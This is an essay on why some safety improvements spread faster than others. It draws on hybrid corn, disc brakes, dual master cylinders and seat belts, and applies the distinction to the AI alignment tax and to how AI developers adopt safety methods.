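# Safety improvements that also improve the product, and how fast they are adopted

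## Safety fixes that pay for themselves and fixes that only cost

Some changes that make a product safer also make it better or cheaper to run. Disc brakes help a driver stop in an emergency, and they also feel better in ordinary driving. Other changes add cost, and the buyer notices no benefit until something goes wrong. Car and aircraft makers have dealt with both kinds for decades, leaving a long record of what they adopted and when. Makers of AI models have a much shorter record. They adopted some safety methods within a few years, but several of those methods also made the product more useful, so it is hard to know how much anyone can learn about the makers from how fast they moved.

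A *bundled fix* is a safety improvement that comes with a gain buyers or makers would pay for anyway. A *pure-cost fix* gives its adopter no commercial gain apart from the safety itself. A pure-cost fix can still help sell a product, because some buyers will pay for safety. A nervous parent may pay extra for a car with a good crash rating, but the fix behind the rating is still pure-cost if nobody would want it without the safety benefit.

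Most real fixes fall between these two extremes. To place one, it helps to know who pays for it, who benefits, and whether and how soon the buyer notices the gain. A softer bonnet, for example, costs the car buyer money but protects pedestrians. Buyers can see fuel savings on next month's bill, but they may never notice the benefit of a fix that prevents one crash in a lifetime of driving, because they can't know they would have crashed without it. The two kinds of fix differ in whether anyone has a selfish reason to want them, not in price, since a bundled fix can be expensive and a pure-cost fix can be nearly free.

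### What counts as adoption

People use the word "adoption" for at least three events. A maker *offers* a fix once customers can order it, and *fits* it once the product leaves the factory with the fix installed. Somebody *uses* it only if it is working at the moment of danger. If a driver is sitting on the seat belt, the maker has offered and fitted it, but the driver isn't using it and gets no protection from it.

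The best data on these differences come from hybrid corn, a crossbred seed with higher yields that American farmers began switching to in the 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1960) explained why some places switched much later and more slowly than others by separating the arrival of good seed from the farmers' response to it. Breeders had to develop a new hybrid for each locality, and seed companies went first to the districts where they expected the largest profits. Parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama reached that share after 1948, mostly because there had been little hybrid seed worth planting there before then. Even where good seed was on sale, almost no farmer switched the whole farm to hybrids on the first try.

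Companies behave in much the same way. The economist Edwin Mansfield looked at 30 American railroads that switched from steam to diesel locomotives. More than 70% took over eight years to finish switching, and a tenth took over 14, according to Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* (2005). Counting the railroads that owned at least one diesel would not have shown how long the full switch took.

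### The adoption curve

New products tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts come round. The usual formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve:

$$\text{share}(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(t-t_0)}}$$

Here $t_0$ is the date at which the share reaches one half, and $b$ sets how steeply it rises. The ratio of the share that has adopted to the share that has not is $e^{b(t-t_0)}$. This ratio is 1/9 when 10% have adopted and 9 when 90% have, so it must grow 81-fold in between, which takes $\ln 81 / b = 4.39/b$ years. The *adoption time* is this 10%-to-90% span, measured among new products, and it halves when $b$ doubles.

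Monthly Review's *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn*, for example, reports that the use of hybrid corn in the United States rose from 13% in 1937 to 88% in 1945. The ratio of adopted to not adopted rose from 0.15 to 7.3 in those eight years, which makes $b$ about 0.49 and the adoption time about nine years. Individual districts could move much faster, since the national figure combines places that started more than a decade apart. In Griliches's units, a slope of 1.00 meant that adoption took four years to go from 12% to 88%, or about 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90%.

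The curve has weaknesses that matter for safety fixes. It assumes that everyone eventually adopts, but in the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, hybrids levelled off at between 30% and 60% of the acreage because the seed was unprofitable on poor land. Griliches handled this by giving each area its own ceiling, but an area with a ceiling below 90% has no adoption time to report. The formula also holds $b$ fixed, although the innovation may get cheaper and better as it spreads. Griliches later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with a curve driven by time, and that he had tried a version in which profitability drove adoption directly. Metcalfe adds that many real curves climb early and then trail off, so the shape alone is poor evidence about the process that produced it.

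A *mandate*, a legal requirement to fit or use a fix, can make the adoption curve even more misleading, because adoption can rise very steeply even when no buyer asked for the fix.

### Why profit should make the curve steeper

In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the adoption of hybrid corn in American states and districts, and found that the profit from switching at least partly explained the differences in slope. Hybrids outyielded ordinary corn by roughly 15 to 20% nearly everywhere, which meant an extra 7.5 to 10 bushels an acre on land that gave 50 bushels, but only 3 or 4 on land that gave 20. The high-yield areas switched faster. Much of the remaining variation was correlated with corn acreage per farm, since a farmer with more corn had more to gain.

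Griliches gives two reasons for the link. People react faster to a bigger reward, and they also learn sooner that a more profitable innovation is worth adopting. Farmers doubted that the new seed was any good and had to find out by trying it. Because weather and soil also affect the yield, a large improvement is clear after a harvest or two, while a small one takes years to detect.

Mansfield asked the same question about industry in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961). He followed twelve innovations, such as the diesel locomotive and the continuous mining machine, through the major firms of four industries. His model starts from the firms that have not yet adopted. The fraction of them that switch in a given period depends on how many others already have, on how profitable the innovation is and on how much capital it takes. In its simplest form, with $s$ for the share of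 firms that have adopted, this is

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = b\,s\,(1-s)$$

and the solution is the logistic curve above. Half the firms in an industry typically took five to ten years to begin using an important innovation, and often longer. Profitability and capital cost together accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in $b$ from one innovation to another, as Metcalfe reports. That is a remarkably tight fit for data on human decisions. It also rests on twelve innovations, and Mansfield was careful to attach caveats to the quality of his data.

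Not everyone accepted that profit was the main reason for adoption. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, the standard textbook on how new ideas spread, put the share of variation that profitability explained in Griliches's corn data at only about 30%. Everett Rogers thought it "ridiculous" to treat economic factors as the sole predictors, and suggested that Griliches might have learned something by interviewing a farmer. In Kansas, researchers had found that farmers' uptake of hybrid sorghum depended more on how well it fitted what they already did than on what it earned. A later reanalysis of the corn data concluded that profit and fit work together. That seems reasonable, and it means profit should speed adoption but not determine it alone.

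Griliches also predicted that a closer look at cases where farmers seemed to have passed up a profit would show that the change had been less profitable than it appeared. He may well have been right about corn, but applying the same reasoning to safety would make the claim that profitable fixes spread fast impossible to disprove. Evidence for a fix's commercial gain has to come from prices, running costs or what customers chose, not from how fast the fix spread.

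The evidence also covers a limited range. Griliches and Mansfield compared innovations that paid well with innovations that paid less well, and neither studied a set that earned nothing. If $b$ drops to 0.1, the formula gives an adoption time of 44 years, and as $b$ approaches zero, the time grows without limit. These figures are not reliable forecasts, because laws, lawsuits and conscience can also lead a company to adopt a fix, and neither model includes them.

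The number of adopters also matters. Griliches granted that personality, education and social position help explain which farmers adopt first, but he thought these differences mostly cancel out across a whole country. There is much less reason to expect them to cancel out among the handful of companies that build the most capable AI models, because one unusual chief executive could change the average.

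### Rewards that consist of nothing happening

Rogers used the term "preventive innovations" for things people adopt to avoid an unwanted future event, such as insurance, inoculations, soil conservation and seat belts. He argued that they spread unusually slowly because the reward comes at some unknown later time, if at all, and because other people cannot easily see it. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002) applies the same reasoning to programmes against addiction, where a person has to act now and the benefit is that a bad condition never develops.

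This fits well with Griliches's argument about learning. Suppose a device cuts a driver's yearly risk of death from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Among a million drivers, it would reduce deaths from about 200 a year to about 100, and a government statistician would notice quickly. But someone who paid for the device could drive with it for fifty years and learn nothing from experience about whether it works, while corn farmers could at least look at their harvest.

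Scurvy is Rogers's best-known historical example, but it supports his argument less well than it first appears to. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003, 5th ed.) describes how Captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the crew of one of his four ships in 1601. That crew stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 sailors on the other three ships had died by halfway through the voyage. The British Navy adopted citrus juice in 1795, nearly two centuries later, and the merchant marine followed in 1865. Over the same period, the Navy readily accepted new ships and guns.

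But the reward here was quick and easy to see. Lancaster had to move men off the healthy ship to keep the others sailing, so the juice had practical value on top of the lives it saved, and by the definitions above it looks more like a bundled fix. Rogers attributes the delay to three things: rival remedies had supporters, Captain Cook's reports did not support citrus, and James Lind, the naval physician who repeated the test in 1747, had little standing. A fix that has practical benefits can still wait a very long time if the people in charge do not believe that it works.

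A recent survey had the opposite result. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023), in *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, asked 284 people in Finland about renting a solar panel or signing up for solar electricity. The innovation's preventive quality, in this case limiting climate change, was the strongest positive influence on people's intention to adopt. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen had expected that presenting an innovation as preventive would put people off, because the outcome of successful prevention is a "non-event". However, the respondents had found the survey on an electricity company's website, and they were stating intentions about a contract with a basic fee of only about €4 a month. Rogers's claim is about what people actually adopt, and people who say they intend to adopt something may not follow through.

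### The alignment tax

In AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, the *alignment tax* is the performance, money or time a developer loses by making a model safer. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, treats it as the loss from insisting on aligned systems when unaligned ones are available. LessWrong's *Alignment tax* (2022) describes two extremes, one with no tax, where a developer might as well align the system, and one with a tax so high that alignment is impossible in practice.

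For the performance part there is an exact definition. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, take a model's score on a set of general tests, written $\Phi$, before and after safety training:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\text{before}) - \Phi(\text{after})$$

If a model scores 70 before a safety fix and 67 after it, the tax is 3. If it still scores 70, the tax is zero. If it scores 72, the tax is −2, and the model is better as well as safer. The best-known candidate for a negative tax is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate higher.

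The tax depends on the method as well as the goal. Sun and colleagues estimated which directions of change in a model would damage its general abilities, and removed those directions from each step of safety training. With two stages of training, the average gain across their tests of safety, truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness rose from 34% to 43% on one small open model and from 20% to 33% on another. Their formula omits some effects. They note that separate safety checks on a running model slow its answers, but a test score would not measure that delay or the sales a company loses by launching three months late.

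A method with a negative tax is close to a bundled fix, as long as customers care about what it improves. A method with zero tax is still a pure-cost fix in the sense that developers have no commercial motive to adopt it, even though they lose nothing by doing so. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits Christiano with distinguishing between finding ways to pay the tax, for instance by persuading developers or helping them to coordinate, and reducing it through better methods. Reducing the tax does not always work, so it still matters how developers behave when safety earns them nothing.

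Safety methods may not always improve the product, and some will probably continue to be expensive, take time or reduce performance without attracting customers to make up for it. Developers quickly adopted methods that also improved their products, but they could have done so out of concern about safety, ordinary commercial interest, or both. It is therefore unclear whether that speed gives any reason to expect them to adopt methods without commercial benefits.

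## Disc brakes and dual master cylinders in American cars

Between 1965 and 1977, American carmakers replaced the front drum brakes on ordinary cars with disc brakes, which buyers liked because they made the car handle better. They also replaced the single master cylinder, the pump behind the brake pedal, with a dual one, which makes no difference to the driver until a brake line leaks. That made discs a bundled fix and dual master cylinders a pure-cost fix. Both were rare in 1965, and the same companies decided whether to fit them to the same cars. Dual cylinders reached every new domestic car in 1967, ten years before discs did, although discs should have spread first if profit alone set the pace.

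### How the brakes work

When a driver presses the pedal of a hydraulic brake, the master cylinder pushes fluid through pipes to the wheels. The fluid forces friction material against a piece of metal that turns with the wheel, and the friction converts the car's motion into heat. In a drum brake, the metal is a hollow drum, and two curved shoes push outward against its inside. In a disc brake, the metal is a flat disc, and a clamp called a caliper squeezes it between two pads.

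Drum brakes trap heat, and after repeated hard stops their hot surfaces grip less well, a problem known as *fade*. A drum also expands away from its shoes as it heats up, and in the worst case the shoes can no longer reach it, whereas a hot disc expands towards its pads. The pads cover only about an eighth of the disc, according to 24 Hours of Le Mans' *Jaguar “brakes” with the drum tradition to usher in the disc era*, so the rest can cool in the open air. Discs also shed water quickly, while a drum can fill with it if the car drives through a flood.

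Drums have one advantage over discs, which is that they need less pedal pressure, because the turning drum drags the shoes harder against itself. Discs lack this effect and usually need power assistance on larger cars. But the same effect makes drums harder to control. Their braking force rises faster than the pressure on the pedal, so the wheels lock more easily, and a small difference in adjustment between left and right can pull the car to one side. With discs, the force rises roughly in proportion to the pressure, and the driver can feel this at every stop. Discs do not inherently stop a car in a shorter distance, though.

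In a car with a single master cylinder, all four brakes share the same fluid, so a bad leak anywhere can leave the driver with no brakes. A dual master cylinder has two chambers, each with its own circuit. Typically, one circuit serves the front brakes and the other the rear in rear-wheel-drive cars, while in front-wheel-drive cars each circuit serves one front wheel and the rear wheel diagonally opposite. If one circuit fails, the driver can still stop with the other, but over a longer distance. A difference in pressure between the chambers also turns on a warning light, which gives the driver a chance to repair a slow leak before it becomes an emergency.

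### From racing cars to American showrooms

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester patented a disc brake in 1902 but made little use of it. Aircraft already had disc brakes when Jaguar and the tyre and wheel company Dunlop developed them for racing in the early 1950s (Howard, 2014, *Disc Brakes*). The aircraft designs were of limited help, because a plane brakes hard once every few hours and a racing car many times a minute. In 1952, the fluid in Jaguar's brakes still boiled on tight circuits, and the pedal would drop to the floor, but the brakes worked by the 24-hour race at Le Mans in 1953. At the end of the longest straight, the Jaguars could stop in about half the distance other cars needed, and the winning Jaguar was the first car to average over 100 miles an hour in the race. John Wyer, a veteran of the race, complained that Jaguar had won because its car was very good, regardless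 of the brakes.

Citroën put front discs on the DS, a production saloon, in 1955. American buyers could at first get them only on imported cars. *Ford's Second Generation Disc Brake* (Beevers and Hogan, 1968) reports that Ford then made them standard on the 1965 Lincoln and Thunderbird and optional on the 1965 Mustang, and that by 1968 it offered them as the power-brake option on all its car lines. Full-sized Chevrolets mostly switched to discs in 1970 and 1971, and the Ford Maverick, a cheap compact, in 1975 and 1976. Expensive cars got discs first, as one would expect of a feature that buyers pay for.

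The first American models with disc brakes appeared more than sixty years after Lanchester's patent. The adoption time excludes this wait for a suitable product, as it does for hybrid corn in Alabama.

### Two adoption curves

The best adoption figures come from *A Preliminary Evaluation of Two Braking Improvements for Passenger Cars* (Kahane, 1983). Charles Kahane worked for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, and drew the figures from industry yearbooks and repair manuals.

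| Model year | New domestic cars with front discs | New domestic cars with dual master cylinders |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0% | 0% |
| 1963 | 0% | 9% |
| 1965 | 2% | 7% |
| 1966 | 3% | unknown |
| 1967 | 6% | 100% |
| 1968 | 13% | 100% |
| 1969 | 28% | 100% |
| 1970 | 41% | 100% |
| 1971 | 63% | 100% |
| 1972 | 74% | 100% |
| 1973 | 86% | 100% |
| 1974 | 84% | 100% |
| 1975 | 93% | 100% |
| 1976 | 99% | 100% |
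| 1977 | 100% | 100% |

The disc figures follow the logistic curve fairly well. In 1969 the ratio of cars with discs to cars without was 28/72, or 0.39, and in 1973 it was 86/14, or 6.14. This gives

$$b = \frac{\ln(6.14/0.39)}{4} \approx 0.69, \qquad \text{adoption time} = \frac{4.39}{0.69} \approx 6.4 \text{ years}$$

In the table, discs took closer to seven years to go from 10% to 90% of cars, passing 10% between 1967 and 1968 and 90% between 1974 and 1975. The share of cars with discs fell slightly in 1974, and the share with power brakes fell from 76% to 67%, so buyers may have moved to smaller, cheaper cars. Even at seven years, discs spread faster than hybrid corn did across the United States.

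Dual master cylinders do not follow the logistic curve. Their share stayed between 7% and 9% from 1962 to 1965, with no sign of growth, then reached 100% two model years later. The adoption time was under two years, but the logistic formula never reaches 100%, so these figures do not give a value for $b$.

The law probably caused the jump. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, around the time the 1967 models were going on sale. Standard 105, the federal brake standard, took effect on January 1, 1968, and drew heavily on practices that the Society of Automotive Engineers had recommended since 1966. It required a split braking system, although Kahane (2015) notes in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* that a maker could keep a single circuit if the car passed harder stopping tests after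 a partial failure. The makers acted before they had to, and we cannot tell from the dates alone whether they would have done so if they had not expected a mandate. But after four years in which the fix did not spread, it is hard to believe that every company independently decided to pay for it at the same time.

Regulation probably helped discs spread too. No federal standard has explicitly required them, but in November 1970 NHTSA proposed a version of Standard 105 with stricter tests for brake fade and wet brakes. It planned to apply these tests from October 1972 but, after several revisions, did so only from January 1976. Some cars with drums on all four wheels passed, but discs made passing easier, and Ford listed them first among the changes it made to comply. Kahane concluded in 1983 that the standard had probably sped up the switch to discs, and that customers' preferences must also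 have played a major role.

The timing suggests that customers mattered more, at least early on. Discs were on 41% of new cars in the 1970 model year, before NHTSA published its proposal. When the proposal came out, makers were already building the 1971 models, 63% of which had discs. The companies may have seen tougher tests coming, so we can't attribute the 6.4 years to customer demand alone, but it is still better evidence about demand than the jump in dual cylinders.

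### What each fix cost and how many lives it saved

Kahane estimated the yearly benefits once every car on the road had both disc brakes and dual master cylinders. The costs are per car, in 1982 dollars, and the bracketed ranges are his confidence bounds.

| | Dual master cylinders | Front disc brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Added purchase price | $9.50 | $2.90 |
| Extra fuel over the car's life | $2.25 | $5.21 |
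| Extra repairs over the car's life | $5.20 | $12.97 |
| Total cost per car | $16.95 | $21.08 |
| Deaths prevented a year | 260 (220–310) | 64 (38–90) |
| Injuries prevented a year | 24,000 | 5,700 |
| Reported accidents prevented a year | 40,000 | 9,800 |

With 10 million cars sold a year, dual cylinders cost about $170 million a year and discs about $210 million. That is roughly $650,000 per death prevented for dual cylinders and $3.3 million for discs. Counting injuries and property damage widens the gap between the two. Dual cylinders prevented $132 million of property damage a year, more than three quarters of their cost, while discs prevented $32 million. Car owners paid for both improvements, but some of the people saved were pedestrians or occupants of other cars.

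To get these estimates, Kahane had to separate the effect of better brakes from the effect of age, because older cars have more brake defects and the cars without the new brakes were older. He used North Carolina crash records for 1971 to 1981, in which police noted whether defective brakes had contributed to a crash. He grouped the crashed cars by model year and calendar year, then regressed the share with defective brakes on the share built with each improvement, controlling for age and weight. Dual cylinders lowered the share with defective brakes from about 2.0% to 1.3%, which Kahane took to mean that they prevented 0.7% of all crashes. Texas records gave the same figure. About 37,500 people a year died in crashes involving a passenger car, and 0.7% of that is about 260 deaths.

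The effect of disc brakes was harder to measure because they came in so gradually that the regression could attribute the effect of age to them. The first estimate was that discs prevented 0.6% of crashes. Kahane then used an analysis that split the cars into 20 groups of similar models, since each model switched over a much shorter period than the whole fleet, and the estimate fell to 0.17%. As a check, the analysts added imaginary brake improvements in 1969 and 1975 to see whether these would also appear to prevent crashes. In North Carolina they did not, and the estimate for discs barely changed. In Texas the estimate for discs was never statistically significant, and it disappeared in the same test.

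National records of fatal crashes showed a much larger effect for discs, 0.55%, but they contained too few brake-defect cases to split by model. Kahane used the 0.17% figure for deaths as well. The only conclusions about discs he considered firm were that they did no harm and that they prevented less than 1% of accidents.

The cost of discs is also uncertain. Kahane compared seven models that had drums in 1966 and discs in 1968, and in three of them the brakes had become cheaper. Repairs made up most of the cost, and his estimate for them relied partly on what garages and dealers around Washington told him. So the ranking of the two fixes is more trustworthy than the exact cost per life saved.

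### Better handling without fewer crashes

The first regression gave the same 0.6% reduction for discs on wet roads, in the hills of western North Carolina and in the state as a whole. If their resistance to water mattered, discs should have prevented more brake-defect crashes on wet roads, and if their resistance to fade mattered, they should have prevented more in the hills. Investigators in Indiana who examined 420 crashed cars in depth had not traced any of the crashes to fade or wet brakes. Kahane suggested that such failures were rare, that drum brakes had become nearly as good at resisting them, and that many drivers knew to use a low gear on long descents or to pump wet brakes until they worked again.

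Better pedal feel should have helped drivers avoid running into the car in front, so Kahane checked whether cars with discs were less often the striking car in rear-end crashes. The difference was 0.2%, far too small to distinguish from chance, and in injury crashes, on wet roads and in hilly regions, cars with discs were slightly more often the striking car. A later paper, *Statistical Evaluation of Brake Safety Improvements for Passenger Cars* (Kahane and Ichter, 1984), also found no significant reduction in accidents other than brake failures. Kahane tentatively concluded that discs mainly prevented crashes in which badly maintained brakes pulled a car to one side, so as far as he could measure, the pedal feel that sold discs was not what saved lives.

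### Offsetting behaviour

Drivers may also have offset some of the safety benefit by taking more risk, for example by driving faster with better brakes. This is called *offsetting behaviour*. Before American cars had disc brakes, Gibson and Crooks (1938) argued in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving* that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because drivers would learn the new stopping distance and keep the same relative margin as before.

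Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, expressed the possibilities in a formula:

$$\Delta S_{\text{act}} = (1+f)\,\Delta S_{\text{eng}}$$

Here $\Delta S_{\text{eng}}$ is the fraction by which harm would fall if nobody changed how they drove, $\Delta S_{\text{act}}$ is the fraction by which it actually falls, and $f$ measures the drivers' response. If a device would prevent 10% of crashes with driving unchanged but prevents only 4%, $f$ is −0.6. At −1 the drivers' response cancels the whole gain, and below −1 the device increases harm. Evans describes Swedish drivers who took a bend faster on studded tyres, but not by enough to use up all the extra grip, which puts $f$ between −1 and 0.

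The best experiment on brakes tested antilock systems, which release and reapply the brakes many times a second to stop the wheels from locking, so that the driver can still steer. One forecast was that they would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes in Germany. In Munich, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without them, so riskier drivers could not choose the better brakes. Some types of crash became less common and others more common, but the total number did not change. Evans adds that the extra crashes were less severe than the ones prevented, so antilock brakes probably did reduce harm, though by less than expected. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* lists six ways the drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. However, the crash data came from 1981 to 1983 and the behaviour data from 1985 and 1986, so the researchers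 did not observe the driving that led to those crashes.

Later American studies also found that antilock brakes helped less on the road than on the test track. NHTSA's first evaluation, in 1994, suggested that cars with antilock brakes hit other vehicles less often on wet roads but ran off the road more often. In a 2009 follow-up, which Kahane summarised in 2015, NHTSA estimated that antilock brakes prevented 6% of all reported crashes involving cars. Fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 13% and fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 9%, leaving no clear effect on fatal crashes overall.

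NHTSA tested whether antilock brakes lead people to drive faster and found no significant effect. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured the speeds of passing cars in Ohio with a laser gun and used their licence plates to find out which had antilock brakes. The cars with antilock brakes were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant. NHTSA also lent people instrumented cars for one month with antilock brakes and one month without, and found no significant difference in speed, following distance or lane changes. Mazzae and colleagues concluded that drivers were not adapting to antilock brakes in real traffic.

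That conclusion is a little too strong. *Effectiveness of ABS and Vehicle Stability Control Systems* (Burton, Delaney and colleagues, 2004) describes a study of taxis on the way to Oslo airport in which drivers with antilock brakes followed other cars more closely. It also offers explanations that do not involve extra risk-taking. A driver who can still steer may swerve around a car and hit a tree, and a driver who doesn't know the system may lift off the pedal when it vibrates. Inexperience would explain why the extra risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash in one set of General Motors cars fell from 18% in 1993–95 to 4% in the next three years. In a British survey by TRL, a transport research laboratory, drivers who knew more about antilock brakes also reported fewer accidents in cars that had them.

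Kahane had no experiment on discs comparable to the Munich one. His finding that discs did not reduce rear-end collisions could mean that better pedal feel does not improve safety, or that it does but drivers offset the gain by following more closely. His main method measured brake-defect crashes as a share of all crashes, so it could not detect a general rise in risk-taking either. If discs had led drivers to have 5% more crashes of every other kind, that share would have fallen from 1.30% to 1.24%. That drop, about a third of the reduction he credited to discs, would have looked like a benefit.

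Antilock brakes are an imperfect guide to disc brakes. They act only when a wheel is about to lock, while a driver feels disc brakes at every stop and has far more chances to adjust to them. Evans expected $f$ to be very close to zero for safety features that most drivers do not know about, such as beams inside car doors. Few drivers would notice a dual master cylinder in normal use, so drivers probably kept nearly all of its safety benefit. Disc brakes improved handling, which helped sell them but also gave drivers a reason to brake later.

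## Seat belts, which had to be required twice

A seat belt works only if someone fastens it, whereas a dual master cylinder protects drivers without any action on their part. Belts therefore had to be adopted twice, first by carmakers and then by the people in the cars. Carmakers fitted front lap belts to nearly every new American car by 1965, nine years after Ford and Chrysler first offered them as a factory option. Drivers took far longer to start wearing them. Only 11% wore a belt in the early 1980s, and the share first passed 90% in 2016. Most of the increase in both installation and use came with laws that required it.

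### Ford tries to sell safety

The first belts in ordinary cars were lap belts, which cross the hips but do not restrain the chest. The carmaker Nash put them in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that owners had used only 1,000 of them, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation. George Romney, who ran Nash's successor company, later told Congress that customers had wanted dealers to take the belts out.

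Ford made a more serious attempt. Its engineers compared 81 crashed cars with belts to 81 similar ones without them, and found about 60% fewer injuries in the cars with belts. For 1956, Ford gave all its cars stronger door latches, a steering wheel with a recessed hub and a mirror that was less likely to shatter. Lap belts and a padded dashboard were options, at $25 for both or $16 for the padding alone. Ford did not dare make belts standard, because five belts a car at about $5 each would have cost more than $37 million a year. It still set aside a third of its advertising budget of nearly $22 million to promote safety.

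Between 11% and 14% of Ford's customers ordered seat belts (Ford's figures vary), and 45% ordered padding. By comparison, 25% of buyers chose Ford's automatic transmission in its first year as an option, and only 4% chose power steering in its first year. Suppliers that had been selling about 50 buckles a month now needed 1,000 a day, and dealers ran short.

Meanwhile Chevrolet, the main brand of General Motors (GM), pulled ahead with a restyled car and advertisements about horsepower. Ford dropped the safety theme within months. Many people in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell, according to the museum note to The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

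Ronan argues that they drew the wrong lesson. Ford's share of the market rose slightly, from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while GM's stayed at 50.8%, so there is no sign that the campaign drove customers away. These shares are probably a better guide than Ronan's sales figures, which are inconsistent and put the decline in the whole market at 15% in one place and 27% in another. The rise in Ford's share is weak evidence that the campaign attracted customers, because Ford also raised its advertising budget by 30% that year. The orders do show that some buyers would pay for belts, but at least 86% did not.

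Ronan also blames Ford's retreat for a ten-year delay and 200,000 deaths. That number is much too high, because it relies on Ford's forecast that belts would halve the 40,000 road deaths a year. Kahane's 2015 study estimated that a front lap belt reduces deaths by 27%. At that rate, belts would have saved perhaps 8,000 to 11,000 people a year in the 1960s if everyone had worn them, and very few people did.

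### How belts got into every car

Wisconsin required front lap belts in new cars in 1961, and by 1964 about half the states had similar laws, though some required only anchorage points. American carmakers made front lap belts standard in 1964 or 1965. In Kahane's table, the share of new cars with them rises from 20% in 1960 to 80% in 1964 and 99.7% in 1965. The early figures rise by exactly 15 points a year, so they look like estimates interpolated between a few known values. If the figures are right, adoption took five or six years, slightly less than for disc brakes.

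That result fits poorly with the idea that pure-cost fixes spread slowly, although the state laws explain much of it. Demand also contributed, since belts had apparently reached a fifth of new cars before the first state required them, whereas dual master cylinders stayed below 10% until federal regulation was imminent. The federal standard that took effect in January 1968 mainly added shoulder belts, because carmakers already fitted lap belts in front and had nearly finished adding them in the back.

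Lap belts keep people from being thrown out of the car, but in a frontal crash the upper body still folds forward over the belt, which can injure the abdomen. Kahane reports that lap belts in the back seats of cars had no net effect on deaths in frontal crashes. Volvo's better design, the three-point belt, holds the hips and chest with a single buckle. Volvo made it standard in Sweden in 1959 and in the United States in 1963, and let other carmakers use the patent for free.

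American carmakers were slow to adopt the three-point belt even though the patent was free to use. Fewer than 1% of new cars in the United States had three-point belts in 1967, and the share stayed at around a quarter from 1969 to 1973. It reached 100% in the 1974 model year, when a federal rule required them. Until then, American makers had mostly installed separate lap and shoulder belts, which were so inconvenient that only 15 to 25% of the people who fastened the lap belt also fastened the shoulder belt. A three-point belt gave the protection of both to anyone who buckled up, and a reel that let the strap move with the body but locked in a crash made it tolerable to wear.

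### The car that would not start

Campaigns to persuade people to wear seat belts had little effect, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). In one survey of cars built between 1968 and 1971, at most 16% of drivers wore only a lap belt and at most 6% wore both a lap and a shoulder belt. From 1972, NHTSA required a light and a buzzer that stayed on for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Drivers got around this by knotting the belt or leaving it buckled behind them. Observers found that 25% of drivers wore belts in 1972 cars with the buzzer, compared with 23% in 1972 cars without it.

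NHTSA then tried a stronger measure, an *ignition interlock* in 1974 models that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had sat down and then buckled their belts, or at least pulled them out. Requiring that order was meant to stop people from getting around the system by leaving a belt permanently fastened. At 138 sites in and around six cities, observers found that 59% of drivers in cars with the interlock wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with only the buzzer. A NHTSA survey of 19 cities found 67% with the interlock and 28% with the buzzer.

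No other measure had worked nearly as well as the interlock, but many drivers hated it. NHTSA had funded only one study beforehand, using rental cars, and a third of the drivers in it said they would disconnect an interlock in their own car. Many owners did, and the gains in seat belt use shrank. In 1974, after a flood of complaints, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or any buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds.

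The replacement was a reminder lasting four to eight seconds. When researchers tried the eight-second version in rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers buckled up, compared with 12.8% with no reminder. Nationally, belt use among drivers fell from 19% in 1976 to 11% in 1979, according to Kahane. People may have overestimated how often they buckled up. In a 1978 survey, about a quarter said they wore belts all or most of the time, but observers that year found 13% of drivers wearing them.

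Congress had left in place the rules requiring carmakers to fit belts. Drivers could ignore a belt, but an interlock made them buckle up every time they started the car, even if they only wanted to move it up the drive.

### Belt laws

In 1984 the transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to phase in protection that required no action by the occupant, either air bags or belts that moved into place automatically. But NHTSA might cancel the requirement if states with two thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws by April 1989. The carmakers, which had fought safety rules on their own products for years, formed a group called Traffic Safety Now and lobbied the states hard for laws that put the duty on their customers.

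The first law, New York's, took effect in December 1984, and by 1987, 29 states had laws. Belt use among drivers rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987. The states never met Dole's condition, so the carmakers had to provide automatic protection anyway. They began with automatic belts, which were cumbersome and unreliable, and then switched to air bags combined with ordinary three-point belts.

Enforcement also made a difference. Under a "primary" law, the police can stop a driver just for being unbelted, while under a "secondary" law they need another reason for the stop. In 2002, belt use was 80% in states with primary laws and 69% in the rest. The gap has since narrowed to about three points, and NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) puts national daytime use among adults in front seats at 91.3%, practically the same as the year before.

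In these surveys, seat belt use took about 34 years to rise from 11% in 1982 to 90% in 2016. The early surveys covered only drivers in 19 cities, so the 34-year figure is rough, but belt use clearly took several times as long to spread as the fitting of belts in cars.

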